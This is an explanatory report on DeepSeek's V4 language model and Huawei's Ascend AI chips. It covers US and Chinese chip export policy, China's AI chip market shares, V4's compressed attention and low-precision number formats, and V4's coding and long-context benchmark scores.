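# DeepSeek V4 on Huawei Ascend chips and the demand for Chinese AI chips

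## Chinese AI chips before DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that became known worldwide in January 2025 for R1, an unusually efficient language model. In April 2026 it released V4, which it had adapted to run on Ascend chips from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. Ascend chips are AI chips (also called accelerators), processors that do the large matrix calculations AI models need. Most developers, in China and elsewhere, had built their models on chips from the American company Nvidia, but US export rules increasingly limited what Nvidia could sell to Chinese buyers. Chinese internet companies sought more Ascend chips around the time of V4's release, and in May 2026 commentators cited the model as proof that Chinese hardware can support competitive frontier models.

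By early 2026, Chinese chips had a much better record at running language models than at training them, and the two tasks place very different demands on hardware. How much V4 proves about Chinese chips therefore depends on whether Huawei's chips trained the model, ran it, or did both.

### Training, inference and what a chip has to do

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of making a model. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each one from those before it. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training is shorter. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that software can score, until it works as an assistant or an agent. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, during which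 the weights no longer change.

Training is harder for a new chip than inference. Thousands of chips share one calculation and have to exchange results after each step before any of them can start the next, so one slow link delays the whole group. A faulty chip can stop the run, and engineers then have to restart from the last saved copy and lose the work since. Small arithmetic errors are also dangerous because the weights carry them into every later step. Inference is easier because one machine or a modest group of machines can answer a request, another can take over if it fails, and programmers only have to get one fixed model running well. Post-training falls somewhere in between, since much of it is inference, in which the model writes many attempts at a task before the software updates the weights.

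Problems with China's chip supply widened this gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing resources, said in 2025 that Chinese-made chips were scattered among many developers and often defective, which made large-scale training much harder, "though not impossible".

Inference has two stages with different hardware needs. In the first, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory speed, as Huawei's Eric Xu explained in a keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). In the second, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. This takes comparatively little arithmetic, but memory speed limits how fast the chip can write, because for every new token it has to fetch the model's weights and its stored results for earlier tokens. Training, according to Xu, needs both fast memory and fast links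 between chips.

Chipmakers advertise arithmetic speed in FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is one operation on numbers with fractions. But the arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them in time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacks of fast memory placed right beside the processor to keep those units supplied with data.

The rest of Nvidia's advantage is software. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's counterpart. Each turns a model's operations into instructions for the hardware and supplies tuned routines for common ones, such as multiplying matrices or passing data between chips. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 stresses that the same chip can perform very differently under different software (*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉*, 2026). Nvidia's customers get mature tools with their chips, and a company that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite and retune code that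 already works. Reuters reported in November 2025 that some Chinese chips already rivalled some of Nvidia's products but struggled to win customers because developers did not want to give up Nvidia's software (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

After DeepSeek released R1, customers had many complaints and requests for Huawei about Ascend. In August 2025, the company promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year.

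### US export controls from 2019 to early 2026

US restrictions on Huawei began before the AI boom. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it controlled goods. 凤凰网 argues that buying the most mature foreign chips and software had until then been the rational commercial choice for a Chinese company, and that the listing changed that view. In 2020 a second rule extended US controls to factories outside the United States that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Huawei got around this rule for a time by using outside design firms to get Ascend chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

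In October 2022 Washington also began restricting chip sales to China as a whole. The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In late 2023 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores, optimised for inference.

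A December 2024 rule affected Huawei's own production more directly because it controlled exports of HBM to all of China. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for making Ascend chips, and Epoch AI has since identified it as the binding limit on Huawei's output. In May 2025, the Commerce Department judged that Huawei had developed the Ascend chips in violation of US controls and warned that anyone using the chips would therefore be in violation too.

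The rules on selling the H20 to China changed repeatedly that year. The Trump administration halted exports of AI chips to China in April and reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2026, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). In August it granted licences on condition that Nvidia give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export such chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires applicants to show that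 the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures and screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. China could also receive no more than half as many chips as US customers bought.

The laboratory test also allows the US government to collect its 25% as an import tariff, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and those bound for China first enter the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats the legality of this arrangement as debatable, partly because a 2018 law forbids fees in connection with export licences.

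### Beijing's measures against Nvidia purchases

By the time Washington had settled on selling the H20, the Chinese government no longer wanted companies to buy it. On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, which the regulator said would let outsiders track it and turn it off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Pride may also have played a part. Two weeks before the summons, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that America was not selling China even its third-best products, and Fortune (2025) linked Beijing's move to restrict purchases to that remark.

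In August Chinese officials demanded that the country's technology companies justify their H20 orders, to steer them towards Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor Cambricon, according to the news site OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report. Beijing in effect blocked the H20 from about that month. In September the cyberspace regulator did much the same to the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and the market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision.

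In the autumn, the government issued guidance that new data centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters. If construction was less than 30% complete, owners had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide. It could have affected many projects, since most Chinese data centres have received some state money and AI data centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

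The H200 met the same resistance in January 2026, the same week Washington formally approved it. Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip was not allowed into the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. A person familiar with the instructions called them "basically a ban for now" in a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Officials deliberately left "necessary" vague, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly limits Nvidia H200 purchases to special cases* (2026), though they mentioned university research laboratories as an example. Reuters could not establish whether Beijing wanted to protect its chipmakers, was still considering a lasting policy, or was blocking the chip to gain leverage in talks with Washington.

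Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or some $54 billion in total, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The same sector would soon be queuing for Huawei's chips, but the orders suggest that many buyers would have preferred Nvidia's if both governments had let them choose. In early April 2026, the H200 had still not gained a foothold in China.

### The Ascend 910 series and the failed R2 training runs

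Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018 and the more powerful 910 in 2019. Two later versions, the 910B and 910C, were the main chips in its AI business when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1's sudden popularity created heavy demand for inference on both chips. Xu recalled that Huawei's cloud division worked around the clock to serve DeepSeek's growing number of users, and that it took its engineers until the end of April to bring inference on the two chips up to what customers needed.

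Xu said Chinese factories would trail in manufacturing technology for "a relatively long time". To compensate, Huawei joined many weaker chips together. In March 2025 it launched a "supernode", which links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough to work as one machine. By September it had installed more than 300 supernodes for over 20 customers.

Training on Ascend chips went worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek after R1's success to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried this with R2, the planned successor to R1, and met persistent technical problems, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help on site. DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its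 latest AI model after technical issues*. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, where Huawei's engineers had had more success.

SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions complaints about unstable Ascend chips and slower connections between chips than Nvidia offered. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei's software had a reputation for being inferior. These criticisms were not specific to the R2 runs, but they fit the outcome, because a long training run across thousands of chips exposes such faults, while a server answering chatbot queries can often tolerate them.

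It is hard to say how much of R2's delay Huawei's chips caused. The Financial Times treated the delay as evidence of the limits of Beijing's push to replace American technology, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) treated it as evidence of the limits of Chinese processors. These conclusions were broader than the evidence, since most of the coverage relied on one newspaper story with unnamed sources. In June, The Information had given a different explanation, relayed by TechNode (2025), that US restrictions had left DeepSeek short of H20s and that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that cannot get enough H20s has an extra reason to try Ascend.

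The episode is evidence that in the first half of 2025, one of China's most capable AI developers could not train a major model on the Ascend chips then available, even with Huawei's engineers at hand. It reveals little about newer chips or smaller training jobs. By October 2025, Chinese chips were running inference for popular models and "beginning to power training runs", according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models online.

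DeepSeek remained interested in domestic hardware. When it released an updated model, V3.1, in August 2025, it said the model's new format suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", but did not name a manufacturer. Four weeks later, on 18 September, Huawei announced a new generation of chips.

### The roadmap of September 2025

Xu presented four chips, with a date and a purpose for each.

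| Chip | Planned availability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | Prefill stage of inference; recommendation systems |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Decode stage of inference; training |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Training and inference |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Training and inference |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, but Huawei packages it with different memory in each. The PR gets a cheaper kind, which is enough for prefill, and the DT gets a faster one. Huawei planned to build the DT into a much larger supernode of up to 8,192 chips, also in the fourth quarter of 2026.

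On this schedule the training chip would arrive months after V4, so the roadmap suggested that the new generation would help DeepSeek with inference first. TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026), published in early April before the model's release, made the same distinction between the two chips. It also cited a Chinese report, which estimated that DeepSeek would have to run both training and inference on Ascend within one to two years before it could develop its main models independently of Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek would also have to stabilise all the underlying software first, from compilers and communication libraries to distributed training systems.

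### How Chinese companies divided their chip spending in 2025

Before the export controls Nvidia had around 90% of China's AI computing market. For 2025 the market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China, in figures that Reuters reviewed and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) published:

| Supplier | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of market |
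|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% |
| All Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million | 41% |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% |

Huawei shipped roughly half of the Chinese cards, around 812,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head came next with about 265,000, followed by Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with around 116,000 each.

Li reports in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* that the brokerage Bernstein put Huawei level with Nvidia in China in 2025. IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped more than two and a half times as many cards as Huawei. In November 2025, Nvidia gave its share as zero, down from 95% in 2022. IDC's and Nvidia's figures differ partly because IDC's cover the whole year, while Nvidia was describing the market after Beijing had shut out the H20.

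Card counts also understate Nvidia's share of spending. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent roughly 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, though Reuters could not verify the figure when Rajan relayed it. Huawei's AI chip revenue that year was $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If both figures are right, ByteDance alone spent more on Nvidia chips than all of Huawei's customers spent on Huawei's AI chips.

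The closest to a direct measure of budgets is a Bloomberg Intelligence survey from July 2026, half a year later. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports that executives said 30% of their accelerator spending went to domestic products and expected 46% over the next 12 months. The survey covered only 60 people from software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Still, a 30% domestic share of spending is plausible alongside IDC's 41% share of cards if Nvidia's cards cost more on average.

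Despite this spending, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and their share had been falling. ByteDance planned to raise its Nvidia budget to about 100 billion yuan in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

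## How V4, released in April 2026, makes long texts cheap to process

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Both have open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own chips. Both also have a context window of one million tokens, which is the most text they can take into account at once. Most Chinese models at the time had context windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, according to Song in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. DeepSeek made the one-million-token window the default across its own services (DeepSeek, 2026).

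A window that long matters mostly for agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps. Each file the agent opens and each command it runs adds text to the context, and the model has to refer back to this growing record for every new token it generates. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how openly available models tended to fail at such work because the task outgrew the context window or the stored record filled the chip's memory.

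### Sizes, experts and training

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the dimensions of the two models.

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 |
| Experts per layer | 384, plus 1 shared | 256, plus 1 shared |
| Experts chosen for each token | 6, plus the shared one | 6, plus the shared one |
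| Tokens in pre-training | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |

V4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, of which about 3% (49 billion) are active for each token. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but the chips have to hold all 1.6 trillion because the next token may need any of them. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active. V4-Pro is therefore much harder to fit into memory than V3.2, while V4-Flash is easier.

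DeepSeek also changed how information passes between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to one running list of numbers. V4 carries four such lists and mixes them at every layer in learned proportions. Earlier versions of this idea often made training unstable in models with many layers. V4 therefore allows no negative proportions and makes every row and column in the table of proportions add up to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal. These "manifold-constrained hyper-connections" are meant to improve the model, but they added 6.7% to the running time of a stage in the training pipeline.

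DeepSeek trained V4 on progressively longer sequences, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million. V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro used it for longer. Both switched to selective attention when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens. For V3.2, DeepSeek had added selective attention to an existing model through further training (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

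### Why ordinary attention is expensive

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every earlier token to get a score for each. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average the earlier tokens' values. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each of which can weight the earlier tokens differently.

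The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and with ordinary attention the chip has to read all of it to generate the next token. In each head of each layer, the millionth token needs a million comparisons, and processing the whole million-token text takes about 500 billion. A text twice as long takes four times as many.

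In an example from *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the cache of one of Alibaba's Qwen models takes up 15 GB at one million tokens, and the chip has to load all of it for every token the model writes. That is about as much data as the model's 17 billion active parameters. But a chip that serves many users at once can load the parameters once for all of them, while it has to load a separate cache for each user. For models that use ordinary attention in every layer, Ho and colleagues estimate that reading the cache takes over 94% of the time per token when a server handles many million-token requests together.

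V3.2 already solved part of this problem. A small component called the lightning indexer quickly scored every earlier token, and the main attention then read only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. But the indexer still had to go through every earlier token in every layer, which *IndexCache* (2026) identifies as a significant share of the computation for long texts. V3.2 also still stored a cache entry for each token. Methods from DeepSeek and others had made the entries smaller but kept roughly one per token (Liu and Li, 2026, *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*). V4 merges neighbouring tokens in the cache, so it has fewer entries to store and search.

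### Compressed Sparse Attention

V4 uses two attention methods in alternate layers. One of them, Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), stores one cache entry for every four tokens in both models, so a text of a million tokens needs 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, its own four and the four before them. The model computes the weights from the tokens themselves, so an informative word can count for more than a comma. Neighbouring entries overlap, presumably to avoid splitting a phrase that crosses the boundary between two blocks.

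Reading 250,000 entries for every new token would still be slow, so CSA uses V3.2's indexer to choose among them. Each merged block also has a short index key of 128 numbers. The new token produces 64 index queries of the same length, and the indexer scores each block as follows:

score(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) × max(0, q(t, h) · K(s))

Here *t* is the new token, *s* is a block of earlier text and *h* runs over the 64 index queries. The indexer multiplies each query q(t, h) by the block's key K(s), replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the results, each weighted by w(t, h), which also depends on the new token. This takes much less computation than full attention, because the queries and keys are short lists of numbers and the result only has to rank the blocks.

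The main attention then reads only the *k* entries with the highest scores, where *k* is 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. Each entry stands for four tokens, so V4-Pro's entries cover 4,096 tokens of text and V4-Flash's cover 2,048, the same number that V3.2 selected individually.

### Heavily Compressed Attention and the sliding window

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges far more tokens at a time than CSA. In both models, it compresses each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens (*m′* in the technical report) into one entry. A million tokens shrink to 7,812 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them, so HCA has no indexer. HCA gives the model a coarse view of the entire text, in addition to CSA's fairly detailed view of a few passages.

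In both methods, a token cannot read the merged entry of a block that is still incomplete, because a token may only use information that comes before it. In an HCA layer, the 100th token of a text would have nothing to read. V4 therefore keeps the latest 128 tokens unmerged in every layer, and each new token reads these along with the merged entries. This sliding window also helps because the most recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one.

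For one layer at one million tokens, the counts are:

| | Ordinary attention | CSA, V4-Pro | CSA, V4-Flash | HCA, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens merged per entry | 1 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| Entries in the cache | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Index keys scored | none | 250,000 | 250,000 | none |
| Entries read | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 512 | 7,812 |
| Recent tokens read unmerged | – | 128 | 128 | 128 |

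V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. The first two layers are HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. V4-Flash begins with two layers that use only the sliding window, and its other 41 alternate between the same two types. For each new token at the end of a million-token text, V4-Pro reads about 281,000 entries across all its layers, while ordinary attention in a model of the same depth would read 61 million.

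The indexers still have to score 7.5 million index keys for that one token, and this number grows with the length of the text, though V4 has made the growth much slower. Merging also loses detail, and V4-Pro finds facts less reliably in a million tokens than in 256,000.

### The KV cache at one million tokens

DeepSeek compares V4's memory use with a common form of attention that has eight sets of keys and values in each layer. Each key and each value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes two bytes. One token then occupies

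2 (key and value) × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes

in every layer. A model with 60 layers needs 245,760 bytes per token, or about 246 GB for a million tokens. V4 needs about 2% of the baseline, or roughly 5 GB.

For V4-Pro, the 2% can be calculated from the design. Half of the layers keep one entry for every four tokens and half keep one for every 128, which averages out at about one entry for every eight tokens. Each entry has only 512 numbers, compared with the 2,048 the baseline stores per token in each layer, because the same list serves as both key and value and all the heads share it. Most of these numbers take one byte instead of two. According to an engineer's blog, yiliu30, an entry takes 584 bytes in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. CSA layers also need about 64 bytes for each index key. Divided among the merged tokens, the total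 is about 82 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 4,096 in the baseline. For a million tokens across 61 layers, that adds up to 5 GB.

By the vLLM developers' own count, at two bytes per number, the cache takes 9.62 GiB (10.3 GB) for V4-Pro and 83.9 GiB (90 GB) for a model of the same depth built like V3.2. In practice vLLM uses smaller number formats, which roughly halve V4's figure and bring it close to DeepSeek's. About 97% of this memory goes to the CSA layers, according to yiliu30's breakdown. HCA adds very little to the cache, but it may not have been necessary. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4-Flash's September successor omits HCA and uses 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash.

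A small cache also takes less space to store between requests. At every step, an agent resends almost the same text with a little added at the end, and a server that hasn't kept the cache has to process all of it again. DeepSeek saves the merged entries on disk and loads them when a request begins with text it has already processed. Saving the unmerged entries for the sliding window for every token would take about eight times as much space as all the merged ones. DeepSeek can instead save only some of them, or none. If it saves none, V4-Pro has to reprocess the last 7,808 tokens (128 for each of 61 layers), which is far less than a million. Song reports that DeepSeek's prices for V4-Flash started at 0.2 yuan, about three US cents, per million tokens of cached input.

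### Arithmetic compared with V3.2

DeepSeek estimated how much V4 needs at one million tokens relative to V3.2:

| | FLOPs for each new token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

The cache figure for V4-Pro is close to vLLM's count, in which V4-Pro's cache is 11.5% the size of V3.2's when both use two-byte numbers.

By a rough calculation, most of the saving in arithmetic comes from scoring fewer index keys. For each token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. That makes 98 billion operations for V4-Pro and 74 billion for V3.2. V4-Pro also needs about 123 billion to score 7.5 million index keys and about 74 billion for the main attention, which brings its total to 295 billion. V3.2's indexer had to score a million keys in each of 61 layers, which took about 1,000 billion operations if the indexer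 was the same size as V4's. V4-Pro's total is then a little over a quarter of V3.2's, close to DeepSeek's figure of 27%.

At this length, V3.2 used most of its arithmetic to choose which tokens to read. V4-Pro scores an eighth as many keys as V3.2, because merging leaves a quarter as many per layer and only half the layers have an indexer.

V4 saves little computation on short texts. For a chat message of a few hundred tokens, nearly all the work is multiplication by the active parameters. V4-Pro has a third more of those than V3.2, so it should need more arithmetic. V4-Flash needs much less than V3.2 at any length.

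### Four-bit and eight-bit numbers

Language models long stored numbers in 16 or 32 bits. V4 stores most of its numbers in FP8 (eight bits, or one byte) or FP4 (four bits). Using fewer bits takes less memory and means less data to move, but it also makes rounding cruder. A four-bit number can take only 16 forms. In V4's version of FP4, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus sign. Every group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, so one group can represent tiny values and another large ones.

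| Part of V4 | Format |
|---|---|
| Expert weights | FP4 |
| Other weights | mostly FP8 |
| Queries and keys in the indexer | FP4 |
| Cache entries | FP8 for 448 of the 512 numbers, 16 bits for the 64 that encode position |

The experts make up most of the model, so storing them in the smallest format saves the most memory. Rounding a finished model's weights to four bits could make its answers worse, so DeepSeek introduced the rounding during post-training. The software kept a precise copy of each expert weight, rounded it to FP4 for every calculation, and applied each training update to the precise copy. This way, the model adapted to the rounded weights it would later run on.

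The indexer works well with low-precision numbers because it only has to rank blocks. DeepSeek also cut the indexer's scores from 32 bits to 16, which doubled the speed of picking the highest ones. The selection still contained 99.7% of the entries it should have.

FP4 saves memory on any chip that can store it, but does not necessarily make the arithmetic faster. V4 multiplies its four-bit expert weights by eight-bit inputs, and DeepSeek notes that existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. Future hardware could in theory do it a third more efficiently. The indexer, by contrast, multiplies four-bit numbers by other four-bit numbers.

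Huawei's 2026 chips support these formats. Xu announced that the Ascend 950 would perform one quadrillion operations per second in FP8 and two quadrillion in MXFP4, the type of FP4 that V4 uses. Tom's Hardware lists neither format for the older Ascend 910C, so that chip has to convert V4's numbers into another format before calculating with them. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes the same difficulty on an older AMD chip without FP4 arithmetic, where unpacking the expert weights during the calculation became one of the main sources of overhead. A 910C would still benefit from the merged cache, which is about a ninth the size of V3.2's even with two bytes for every number.

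### What V4's design does for a chip with limited memory

Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 GB of memory and can read from it at 1.6 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI. Its cheaper memory is only half as fast as the 910C's. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, and Nvidia's B300 reads 8.

Memory capacity limits how many users a group of chips can serve. At half a byte each, V4-Pro's weights take up at least 800 GB, so holding them requires seven 950PRs. A group of 16 has about 2,050 GB, which leaves some 1,200 GB, enough for about 240 conversations of a million tokens each at 5 GB per conversation. With the 246 GB baseline cache, the same chips could hold four. A real server also needs working memory, so both numbers are too high, but the ratio between them would be similar.

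The smaller cache also speeds up decode. Even if a 246 GB cache fitted on a 950PR, the chip would need about 0.15 seconds to read it for each token, limiting output to six or seven tokens per second for one such text. V4-Pro reads about 0.5 GB of index keys and 0.16 GB of selected entries per token, which would take the same chip about 0.4 milliseconds. The active weights now account for far more of the data read, at 25 to 49 GB, but the chip can share those reads among many users.

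V4 saves the same proportion of memory and arithmetic on Nvidia chips, which remain several times faster than Huawei's. But the savings let slower chips do work that was previously impractical for them, while faster chips may have been able to do it already. The savings also matter more in China, where high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip.

The Ascend 950's ability to fetch data in small pieces suits CSA particularly well. The entries that the indexer selects are scattered across memory, so a chip that can only fetch large pieces also fetches a lot of data it does not need. Xu said the new chips would fetch data in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which he called essential for this kind of scattered access.

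Getting the full benefit takes a lot of programming. V4's design breaks the work into many small operations, and a chip can easily spend more time starting them and moving data than calculating. DeepSeek says a straightforward version would have needed hundreds of separate operations, and that it combined most of them into larger ones. The vLLM developers had to do the same on Nvidia chips, where combining one group of operations made that step 10 to 20 times faster. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers further training of V4 on a Huawei supernode, reports the same problem on Ascend chips. Many operations were so short that the fixed overhead of starting them lowered the efficiency of the whole system, which the paper attributes partly to V4's new hyper-connections.

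## V4's coding and long-context results

Commentators who made the case for Huawei's chips in May 2026 drew on V4's scores in coding and on very long texts, which DeepSeek published with the model. V4-Pro roughly matched the best closed American models at contest programming, but trailed at least one of them at working on real software and at handling a million tokens of text.

These are the main results from the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. A dash means that DeepSeek gave no score.

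| Test | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 3206 | 3052 | – | 3168 | 3052 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 56.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
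| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 83.5 | 78.7 | 92.9 | – | 76.3 | – |
| CorpusQA, 1 million tokens | 62.0 | 60.5 | 71.7 | – | 53.8 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both V4 models ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets them reason longest before they answer.

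### Programming contests

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest websites. The model writes a complete program for each problem and passes if the program produces the right output on hidden tests. The score is the percentage of problems it solves on the first attempt. V4-Pro had the highest score in DeepSeek's comparison, about two points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The other contest result comes from an internal DeepSeek test that imitates Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for a rating similar to a chess rating. DeepSeek took 114 problems from 14 top-division contests held from May to November 2025, and V4 wrote 32 solutions to each. For each problem, DeepSeek drew ten of the 32 at random and submitted them in random order to expert-written tests. If the first two failed and the third passed, for instance, V4 got the median score of the human contestants who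 had solved that problem after two failed attempts. V4's total score for a contest determined its rank among the human contestants, which determined its rating. DeepSeek averaged the ratings over all possible draws and then over the 14 contests.

DeepSeek said V4-Pro's rating of 3206 would have placed it 23rd among human competitors, and called this the first time an open model had matched a closed one on this task. V4-Pro leads GPT-5.4 by only 38 points. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that lead should win about 55% of the time, so the two were practically level. Human contestants also lose points as time passes, while V4 received their typical score for each problem regardless of how long it reasoned.

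V4 needs a lot of reasoning to do well in coding contests. With reasoning switched off, V4-Pro solved only 56.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Long reasoning also made up for most of the size difference between the two V4 models, and the smaller one, V4-Flash, had the same Codeforces rating as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Work on real software

The other three coding tests are agentic and take many steps. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Pro works the same way but requires longer, harder changes. Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a job to finish, such as building a program or setting up a server.

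DeepSeek ran V4 on these tests with its own software, which gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model could take up to 500 steps and use up to 512,000 tokens of context, about half its window.

V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, solving one fewer of the 500 problems than Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 also came within three problems of Opus, so by April the test was of little use for comparing leading models. Their scores differed more on SWE-bench Pro, where V4-Pro beat only Gemini. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scored highest.

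The widest gap was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 led V4-Pro by about seven points. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the test's environments were faulty and reported about 72% for V4-Pro on a checked subset, but it did not report rivals' scores on that subset. V4-Flash trailed V4-Pro by 11 points on Terminal-Bench and by two on LiveCodeBench. On terminal tasks, extra reasoning did much less to make up for a model's smaller size.

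DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro on its own engineers' work. More than 50 engineers contributed about 200 difficult tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and DeepSeek kept 30 after quality checks. V4-Pro completed 67% of the 30, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47%, and the best Opus model in the comparison completed 80%.

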